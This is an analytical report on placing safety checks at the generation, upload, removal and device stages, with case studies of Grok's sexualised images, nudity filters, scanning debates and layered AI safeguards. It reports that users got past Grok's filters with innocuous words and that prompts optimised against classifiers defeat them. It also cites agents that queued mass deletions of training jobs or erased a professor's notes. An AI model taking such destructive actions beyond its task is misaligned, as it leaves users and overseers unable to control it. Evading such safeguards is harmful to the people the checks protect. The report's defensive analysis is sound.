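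The main objection to deadlines is that they punish only one kind of mistake. Suppose a platform loses ten cents when it wrongly removes a post, and expects to lose €1,000 in fines when it leaves up an illegal one. It should then remove any reported post with more than about a 0.01% chance of being illegal, according to the cost formula for setting thresholds. The calculation leaves out the loss to the post's author because the platform doesn't bear it. A shorter deadline makes this worse by leaving less time to check whether the report is true.

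Supporters of deadlines can reply that slow removal also does harm, and that the victim has even less influence over the platform than the author does. Lawmakers can also keep the deadline and correct the imbalance by fining platforms for persistent failure instead of single errors, as Germany did, and by requiring a quick appeal.

The reply is convincing for sexual images. The person pictured supplies the missing fact about consent, and hiding a harmless picture for a few days usually does its author little harm. The Take It Down Act lacks a procedure for contesting a removal and would be better with one. The objection is stronger for insults, satire and political claims, because a report adds little beyond the reporter's opinion and a post restored after the debate has moved on has lost most of its value.

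Even when the victim complains immediately, 48 hours may be too long, since most engagement on Facebook comes sooner than that.

### Grok: one owner for the generator and the platform

xAI makes Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. Users could ask Grok for pictures in private, through X or a separate app and website, or address the public account @Grok. When someone asked @Grok to alter a photo, it posted the result publicly in the same conversation. The group could therefore have checked the request, the original photo, the new image and the post before anyone saw it.

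#### How many images Grok posted

Between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

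The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 65% as sexualised. Its estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so many of the images may have been legal. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the total could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

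#### The order of the fixes

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X |
| 28 December | The companies begin investigating and searching for harmful posts |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 January | @Grok stops making images for users who don't pay, and xAI blocks requests to it for sexualised images of real people |
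| 14 January | xAI extends the block to private use of Grok, by its own account |

The companies started at the posting stage by searching for images that were already public. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users had evaded Grok's safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". These words may have worked because some of xAI's classifiers looked for specific key words, such as "child". The companies added the first new restrictions on what Grok would make more than ten days after they began investigating.

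Those restrictions had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a sample of over 20,000 images from @Grok showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The total number of images also fell sharply after 8 January, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen even more than their share did. But the paywall and the block on requests began on the same day, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

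The block was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also report that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics could still generate full nudity. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator that it had extended the block to both on 14 January.

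Removal was much less thorough. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still public on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had made them. After X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. This figure covers only one country and one route to removal, but it suggests that a system based on reports can do little about millions of images.

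#### What regulators have found

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken the country's privacy law. They had no process for getting consent from the people shown, and the Commissioner found that safeguards built in before launch could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost. In its own risk assessment, xAI had rated the occasional generation of such images as a "low" risk.

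X said its measures had cut Grok's violations by about half, but the regulator objected that the original number of violations was unknown. It recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to outside audits and quarterly reports. The regulator cannot effectively enforce its findings, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

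Other cases are still open. Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. By its October update, it had made no finding of a breach and had narrowed the case mainly to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission is investigating whether X met its duties under the Digital Services Act. X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, alleging that they avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026; Outlook India, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, 2026).

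#### Why the generator was the better place to check

The platform usually has better evidence than the developer in the case of the hoax water notice, but with Grok the better evidence was at the generator. The finished post may look like an ordinary bikini photo, while the request shows that a user took a photo of a real, clothed person and asked Grok to undress her. Fingerprints of known images couldn't help with a newly generated picture, and an AI mark would have added nothing because everyone could see that @Grok had posted it.

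X could still have checked @Grok's pictures before publishing them. The newspaper's reporters sorted half a million images with two existing AI models, and X could have used a similar test. That would have stopped many public images, but none of those that users made in the private app and shared elsewhere.

Fixing Grok doesn't protect people from other generators. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the AI-made sexual images posted on X without consent go well beyond those made with Grok. If someone makes an image with an open-weight model on a home computer, no company can check it until it is uploaded.

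The law does not always place checks where the evidence suggests they work best. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the X investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law covers AI images once users share them on a platform, but leaves out some chatbots that talk only to their own user. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, applies closer to where images are generated. Shultz and colleagues want such a ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the websites that direct people to these tools, because otherwise users can switch generators.

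## Placing checks where people see the content

A hoaxer who runs an open-weight model at home avoids every check on the model, and an encrypted messaging app hides the result from the platform. But the recipient's phone must decrypt the message to display it, so software on the phone can examine the content then, whichever model made it and however it arrived.

A check on the phone works best for content that a small classifier can recognise from the image alone, such as nudity. The phone usually has little information about the sender, and the check can't distinguish a hoax water notice from a genuine one.

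| Form of check | Who switches it on | What it reads | What happens on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or AI-origin label | The platform | The post, any mark left by an AI generator, fact-checkers' findings | A notice appears and the reader can carry on |
| Nudity detection for children | Apple or Google, by default | Pictures and videos in certain apps | The phone blurs the picture and shows a warning |
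| Nudity detection for adults | The user | The same | The same |
| Web filter | A parent, an employer or the user | The address or text of a page | The software blocks the page and may record the attempt |
| Scanning before sending | The app's maker, sometimes under a proposed law | Pictures or messages on their way out | The app blocks the item, reports the sender, or both |

### What labels do to readers

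An AI-origin label means only that a model made the text or picture, which may be accurate, whereas a credibility warning means that a claim is false or disputed.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested origin labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages shifted opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, although more than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it.

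*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, did find that people judged a text less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label also made them less interested in the policy the text described, but it didn't change how many supported it. Although the two experiments had different results for accuracy, neither found that a label changed people's opinions, so an AI label looks like a weak defence against propaganda that persuades by argument.

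A label's wording also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Another team compared ten label designs and found that all of them convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but none affected how much people engaged with it.

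The same paper's own survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU tested labels on pictures. Labeling an AI-made picture made people less likely to believe a false claim shown with it, but also made them doubt true claims. When some pictures carried AI labels, people found false claims with human-made pictures more credible.

Labels could hurt the water company. If it illustrates a genuine warning with a picture from a generator that marks its output, the platform labels the warning and some residents doubt it. If the hoaxer uses a real photograph of a treatment plant, the hoax gets no label and seems more credible because other content is labeled.

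#### Why unlabelled posts gain

When some items carry a warning, readers assume that someone has checked the others. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. In a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When the researchers marked some headlines as false, people were willing to share 16% of the marked headlines but 36% of the unmarked false ones.

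If those percentages held however many posts a platform labelled, warnings would reduce the sharing of false posts overall only if they covered about a third of them:

share that must carry a warning = (36 − 30) / (36 − 16) = 30%

The real break-even point is probably lower, since readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Marking true headlines as true removed the effect in Pennycook's experiment, but a platform would have to verify an enormous number of posts to do the same. Explaining the policy to readers doesn't seem to remove the effect, according to earlier work reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which also reports that warnings have only modest effects on belief and sharing.

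AI-origin labels may have a related problem. The same review describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed the set mixed AI and human profiles. Social media also mixes AI and human content, and platforms miss many AI-made items because the marks are absent or unreadable.

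People distrust AI-made work even when it makes no false claims. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when told that AI had made them. A label that reduces readers' trust in an honest author does a small harm, which a platform repeats millions of times if it labels millions of posts.

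### Blurring nudity on a phone

Apple and Google both offer classifiers that run on the phone and check pictures and videos for nudity. They act before the content appears, so unlike a label, they can keep the user from seeing it.

Apple's version for children, Communication Safety, is on by default for users under 18 with a child account. According to Apple, it covers Messages, FaceTime, AirDrop, shared albums and some other companies' apps, and since iOS 27 it also looks for gore and violence. It checks pictures the child receives or is about to send. The phone blurs a flagged picture, explains why, and offers to message a trusted adult or block the sender. A teenager can then choose to view it. If the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 can't view the picture until a parent enters the code, and the parent can use a slider to uncover only part of it.

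Apple doesn't learn that the phone flagged anything unless the recipient chooses to report it. If the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the child can send the content to Apple, which may act against the sender's account or inform the police. Adults can turn on a similar feature, Sensitive Content Warning, which has the same option to report, according to Apple's guide to it.

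Google's sensitive content warnings appear in Google Messages. They are off by default for adults and on for teenagers, who can turn them off. Children with supervised accounts can't, but their parents can through the Family Link app. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a supervised child can still view the picture by pressing "Yes, view" after reading the warning. Apple's passcode, by contrast, stops a young child from seeing the picture.

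Google admits that the classifier sometimes flags harmless pictures and misses nude ones, but publishes no rates. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000. A teenager who receives 20 pictures a day would see a wrongly blurred one about every 50 days, and could uncover it with a couple of taps. If wrong blurs are that rare and easy to undo, a low threshold for blurring makes sense.

#### Filters that parents, employers and users choose

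Other filters block websites, hide posts containing chosen words, or close an app at bedtime. A parent can set them on a child's phone, and an employer can set them on a work laptop. The person using the device may be unable to see or change the rules, and an employer's software can also log what it blocks. A wrong flag then causes more trouble than an extra tap. A nurse whose hospital filter blocks a page about breast cancer has to find someone in the IT department to unblock it, and an employee may have to explain a log entry to a manager.

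A filter that people choose for themselves avoids this problem, since they can turn it off when it annoys them. But because it is optional, few of the people who most need it use it. Someone who enjoys conspiracy theories, for example, is unlikely to install a filter against them.

### Whom a filter protects

A filter directly protects only the people who use it, but it can slow the spread of a post if they would otherwise have reshared it. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, halving the reach of each #climatescam post from the start prevents 60% of those posts. A filter that hid the posts from half the audience would have the same effect if those people were as likely as anyone else to reshare them. But people who choose such a filter probably reshare less than average, so the benefit would be smaller.

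A filter that blurs fake intimate images on recipients' phones can spare them an unpleasant surprise while doing almost nothing for the person in the picture, who bears much of the harm. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of his former partner with an open-weight model and sends it to 30 of her colleagues in an encrypted chat. Even if 20 of their phones blur it, the other ten colleagues have seen it, those 20 know it exists and can choose to view it, and the man still has the file.

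A check on the sender's phone could help the person pictured, because it acts before anyone else has the picture. But Apple's and Google's checks on outgoing pictures warn the sender and let an adult send the picture anyway. These warnings suit a teenager being pressured for a photo, but would not deter an adult who intends harm.

#### The British plan to make the filter compulsory

On 9 September, the UK government announced legislation to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images on their devices (*UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). The block would cover the camera and third-party apps and would be on by default. Only adults who prove their age could turn it off. Ministers had been negotiating with Apple and Google since June and decided that the companies' commitments did not go far enough. If the companies introduce the block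 themselves, the government will reconsider whether it needs the law.

Covering the camera makes sense because children take many of these images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, said that 91% of the reports it dealt with in 2024 contained self-taken images, often made under pressure. A block in the camera would stop children from taking these images. It could also stop a boy from sharing a fake nude of a classmate, which would protect her as well as the recipients.

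The IWF supports the proposal, according to Digital Watch's *UK's IWF backs on-device nudity detection to protect children online*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that privacy experts warn it amounts to scanning. The plan as announced would block images without reporting anyone, so it avoids the worst consequences of a false positive. But it removes the option to tap past a mistake, which limits the harm mistakes do today. A 16-year-old who needs to show a doctor a rash would have no way round the block, and an adult who doesn't want to hand over identity documents would be treated as a child.

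### Scanning that reports to someone else

The same classifier does far more damage if the phone reports its flags to someone else. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day, one in a million shows child abuse, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. It flags 900 abuse images and about a million harmless ones. If the phone only blurs flagged pictures, people have to make about a million unnecessary taps a day to see the harmless ones. If it reports them, the police or the company's reviewers receive about a million false accusations a day, and some of the people accused could lose their accounts or face an investigation, as Mark did over the photos for his son's doctor.

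#### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced a design meant to keep such mistakes very rare. The system would look only for images that child-protection organisations had already identified. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint, compare it with a list of those images' fingerprints, and attach the encrypted result. Apple could read the results only after an account had reached about 30 matches. An employee would then review the matching photos, and Apple would report confirmed abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

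Requiring 30 matches almost eliminates accidents. Suppose one harmless photo in a million matches by chance, and someone uploads 10,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is 0.01, so about one such account in 100 has a single false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 is roughly:

0.01^30 / 30! ≈ 4 × 10^−93

Errors aren't always independent, since 30 near-identical photos of one object could all match by mistake. Still, Mark's photos would probably have been safe under this design, because they were new and therefore not on any list.

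The plan met fierce opposition anyway. Apple postponed it within a month and dropped it in December 2022 (Tsai, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, 2025). Apple kept Communication Safety, which was part of the same announcement, but without the planned option for parents of children under 13 to be notified when the child sent or received a sensitive picture (TidBITS, *Communication Safety requires a Screen Time password in latest systems*, 2024). Critics had pointed out that a notification could endanger a child whose parent was abusive.

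#### What the security researchers object to

Low error rates didn't satisfy the critics because most of their objections aren't about accidental errors. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers set out these objections in *Bugs in our pockets*, first published in 2021. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they argued that scanning on devices is in practice bulk interception spread across everyone's phones.

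They worry mainly that the list can change. A fingerprint doesn't show what picture it came from, so the phone's owner can't check whether the list contains abuse images or, say, a banned political cartoon. A company that has built the system can no longer tell a government that such a search is technically impossible.

Putting the check on the phone also gives a copy of it to the people it is supposed to catch. They can test altered pictures against it as often as they like without anyone noticing, whereas testing a check on a company's server means risking detection with each upload. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its fingerprinting software from existing iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person to trigger false matches, although the human review was meant to catch them.

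Accuracy becomes a stronger objection when the scanner looks for new images or for grooming, because there is no list to match against. In September 2025 almost 500 researchers signed an open letter saying that no filter could detect known and new abuse material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. They also warned that even small changes to an image can defeat the best detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

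#### The case for scanning

Child-protection organisations point out that services that used to match pictures against lists of known abuse material can't do so once encryption stops them from reading messages. Victims live with the knowledge that pictures of their abuse are still circulating. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* cites a study of offenders in which 37% said they had first contacted children through encrypted messaging apps.

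The charity proposes "upload prevention", in which the app compares a picture's fingerprint with a list of confirmed abuse images before encrypting the picture, and blocks it if there is a match. In a survey reported in IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos*, 88% of UK adults agreed that the government should require this. A false match would stop someone from sending a picture but would not necessarily lead to an accusation. The proposal is much milder than Apple's, but it doesn't answer the objection about the list, and a later software update could add reporting. Like any matching against known images, it also misses newly generated ones.

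In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's cybersecurity and intelligence agencies, argued that society need not choose between insecure communications and safe spaces for abusers. They proposed scanning on phones to avoid that choice. Anderson (2022), in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, welcomed the debate but replied that protecting children depends on local police, social workers and teachers, whom software can't replace.

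The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* addresses false positives by comparing scanning with speed cameras and airport security, which also make mistakes that sensible procedures can catch. It adds that PhotoDNA, the fingerprinting system many platforms have used for years, never produced the flood of false accusations that critics predicted. This is a good answer for known images but a poor one for new images, since a classifier for new material flagged Mark, and the human review that followed did not save his account.

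#### Where the European negotiations stand

The EU has argued since 2022 over a proposed child sexual abuse regulation that opponents call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original proposal would have made scanning of encrypted messages compulsory. The member states' governments dropped that requirement from their position in November 2025, and the dispute moved to what companies may do voluntarily.

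Temporary rules adopted in July 2026 and valid until 3 April 2028 let companies scan messages for abuse material unless they are end-to-end encrypted. At least nine governments want the permanent law to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, with a judge's approval in advance. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

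That agreement now looks less secure. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on the device before encryption. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed a new open letter against indiscriminate scanning by 1 December.

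The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will stay in force until April 2028.

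## Dividing the work among the stages

Strict checks at every stage would be expensive and would flag many harmless items. For each kind of harm, someone has to decide which stage should catch most cases and whether a check at another stage would catch enough of the rest to justify the added expense and false alarms.

### A formula for comparing placements

The value of a check is the harm it prevents, less the harm its mistakes do and the cost of running it:

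net harm avoided = N × r × (1 − d) × H − F × C − K

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of harmful items that reach the stage |
| r | Recall, the share of those items that the check catches |
| d | Share of an item's harm already done when the check acts |
| H | Harm that one item does if nobody stops it |
| F | Number of false positives |
| C | Average cost of a false positive |
| K | Cost of running the check, including computing and reviewers' time |

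H, C and K have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. Any price for a fake nude or a lost database is partly a guess, so it makes sense to try several values of H and see whether the ranking of the stages changes.

A blocking check acts before the harm begins, so d, the share of harm done before the check acts, is 0. For removal after publication, d can be large. If removal prevents 27% of exposure, the midpoint of Edelson and colleagues' estimates for Facebook, then d is 0.73. Those estimates are based mostly on spam, so they are only a rough guide to other harms.

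### The same check at three points

The earlier example had 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a check that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Suppose users post 1% of the model's outputs, or 100,000 items, on a single platform, including all 100 harmful ones. Suppose the check is equally accurate wherever it runs, and each harmful item does one unit of harm, all of it through people seeing the post.

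| | Check at generation | Check at upload | Removal after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful items caught | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless items flagged | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 64% | 64% |
| Units of harm avoided, before costs | 90 | 90 | 24 |

The upload check prevents as much harm as the generation check and makes a hundredth as many mistakes, because it doesn't run on the 9.9 million outputs that users keep private. At five minutes per flag, reviewing its flags takes about 12 hours instead of 424. Removal is just as precise, but it happens after almost three-quarters of the harm has been done.

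If the platform won't check at upload, it must choose between checking at generation and checking at removal. The generation check prevents about 66 more units of harm but produces 4,950 more false positives. Running costs aside, it is the better choice if a false positive does less than about 1/75 of the harm of one item. If the user can get around a mistaken refusal by rewording the request, the refusal easily falls below that threshold for a fake nude, but may not for a spam comment.

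#### When nobody posts the harmful outputs

The upload check does so well here mainly because users post all 100 harmful outputs. The next table changes only that assumption.

| Harmful outputs posted | Harm avoided at generation | Harm avoided at upload | Harm avoided by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 24 |
| 50 | 90 | 45 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In the last three rows, the generation check also stops harm that occurs off the platform, for example when someone follows dangerous instructions or sends a picture privately.

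Generation is the better place for a check when enough harmful outputs stay off the platform, and how many is enough depends on the cost of a false positive. Suppose one harmful item does $100,000 of damage. If a false positive costs $1, because a weaker model answers instead, generation is better when more than about one in 1,800 harmful outputs stays off the platform. If a false positive costs $1,000, because the operator bans the user, that share has to exceed 55%.

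### What a second check adds

When two checks run in sequence, N for the later one includes only the harmful items the earlier one missed. In the example, a generation check that catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs leaves ten for the platform. If the upload check catches nine of those and still flags about 50 harmless posts, its precision is about 15%, down from 64%. If the platform runs the same classifier on the same text, it gets the same scores and catches none of the ten.

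Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful items miss only 1% together if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks on the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same items. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, so the second check roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by nine-tenths, as it would if the misses were independent.

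#### How often classifiers make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a check should block. Some of the checks were language models that judged each action, and another was a list of 174 rules that search a command's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
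|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Choosing language models from different companies made little difference. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. An operator who tested the rule list alone would have thought the new rules worthwhile.

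But rules missed 53% of a set of actions that they were not written for. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks either, and someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attackers who knew the defences, on small, older models. One probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it stopped none of the prompts optimised against it.

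Language models also share errors in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Forecasts and law exams differ from safety checks, but these results give little reason to expect a second model's opinion to become more independent as models improve.

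A person can be a weak second check too. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode's classifier missed 116. Human testers rejected only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Every added check also brings its own false positives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the combination refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the safeguards' separate results.

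A second check is most useful when it uses different information from the first, not just a different model. In Anthropic's cascade, for example, the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. A platform can look at an account's age, and a bank can ask the customer.

### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four harms.

| Harm | First check | Second check | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
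| Dangerous biology instructions | Blocking check on the prompt and answer | Review of the user's other conversations | Removal of any instructions that someone posts |
| Fake intimate images | Blocking check on the request, the original photo and the new image | Check at upload | Removal after a report, with matching to block copies |
| Covert political persuasion | Developer's review across conversations and accounts | Platform's search for accounts that work together | Telling readers who ran the accounts |
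| Agent about to delete data | Blocking check before the command runs | A person's approval of the plan | A saved copy that the agent cannot reach |

#### Dangerous biology instructions

Someone who wants to make a pathogen has no reason to post the instructions, so a check at upload would see almost no such cases. A review after the conversation comes too late to prevent most of the harm. Suppose a blocking check catches 90% of harmful answers, while a review the next day catches 95% but can prevent only a fifth of the harm from those it catches. The blocking check then prevents 90% of the harm, and the review prevents 19%. The review is still worth having because it can identify a person who will try again.

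A blocking check can also make the attacks it misses less harmful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising a request and its answer so that older classifiers would not recognise them. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Someone who gets past the check may therefore receive a much worse answer, although the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

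Vetting medical researchers and relaxing the check for them reduces F without reducing recall for everyone else.

#### Fake intimate images

As with Grok, the generator has the best evidence, but its check can't stop images from other generators, so the platform has to check too.

Suppose there are 100 fake images, half from a generator with a check and half from open-weight models. The generator's check catches 90% of its 50, or 45. People post 80% of the remaining 55, or 44, and the upload check catches 60% of those, or about 26, because consent is hard to judge from a picture. Together the checks stop 71 images, compared with 45 for the generator's check alone and 48 for the upload check alone. With these numbers, each check catches many images the other would miss, so both are worth running.

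Removal comes last because people have already seen the picture by then. It still matters for the 18 images that the upload check misses. American law focuses mostly on this stage, even for companies that make the images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC says it objected that victims had no way to request removal of images from the companies' platforms, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

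#### Covert political persuasion

A check that judges an invented resident's comments singly would have very low recall and would interfere with ordinary political writing.

Suppose a campaign plans 2,000 comments. A blocking check that recognised 5% of them would stop 100. If a review of the operator's account had a 60% chance of detecting the campaign after a quarter of the comments, it would stop 900 on average (0.6 × 0.75 × 2,000). The review would also avoid blocking people who write a single angry comment about a tax.

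The platform makes a good second check because it has evidence the developer lacks, such as forty accounts that opened in the same week and always share one another's posts. It can also catch campaigns that use an open-weight model or no model at all. The last stage is informing readers. Labels saying that AI wrote a message did little to reduce its persuasive effect, so it is more useful to tell readers that the "local residents" worked for a foreign government, though that notice reaches them late.

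#### An agent about to delete data

A blocking check suits this case because when it blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually only has to try again. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

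A person may do better reviewing the agent's plan than its individual commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans just because they wanted something else, but they at least seem to read the plans.

A request for confirmation also has to reach a person. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that agents use through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. It found 19 code repositories with tools that ask for confirmation by default before a destructive action. In 13 of them, at least one tool proceeds without human confirmation if the agent's application can't pass the request on. Yang had a related problem with scoring, because one language model often answered that a person should review the action. That model looked like the best of the group only if those answers counted as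 catches, and they aren't catches if nobody is available to review the action.

The last safeguard is a saved copy, which reduces d instead of blocking anything. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager deletions, as in Anthropic's real cases, and a copy restores 90% of what each one destroys, the remaining loss is 1.7%. This works only if the agent can't also delete the copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he asked it to renumber pages. He recovered them because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not reach them. PocketOS, by contrast, lost its backups along with its database.

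*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. In the paper's tests, restoring the old version of a whole file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

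### Objections to checking early or late

#### Open-weight models escape the checks

Critics argue that checks on commercial models mostly inconvenience honest users, because anyone else can switch to an open-weight model. In the formula, switching reduces both N and the harm that each block prevents. If half of the 90 blocked users get an equally good answer elsewhere, the check prevents 45 units of harm instead of 90.

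If the strongest commercial model is better at biology than any open-weight model, a check on it prevents the extra harm that its better answers would have made possible. That benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve, so the developer should recalculate it whenever a strong one comes out.

Many people who make harmful images use whatever tool is easily available, as the surge in requests to Grok showed. A check on that tool stops those who won't bother to install another model. Stopping the rest depends on companies that host open-weight models, on platforms and on the police.

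#### Developers should not judge lawful speech

When a developer's model refuses to write something legal, the developer restricts what people can say before they have said it, and few of them can appeal. This is a serious objection to broad rules. Where to draw the line can quickly become contentious, even for a harm that almost everyone condemns. Minnesota lawmakers voted 197 to 1 to ban AI nudification, and xAI sued. According to Fortune (2026), xAI argues that the law's definition of an "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks nudification apps deserve public contempt but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad".

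A federal judge declined on 4 September to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while the case continued, but did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment (Ticong, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). The judge wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the generation of nudified images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). A federal appeals court put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling.

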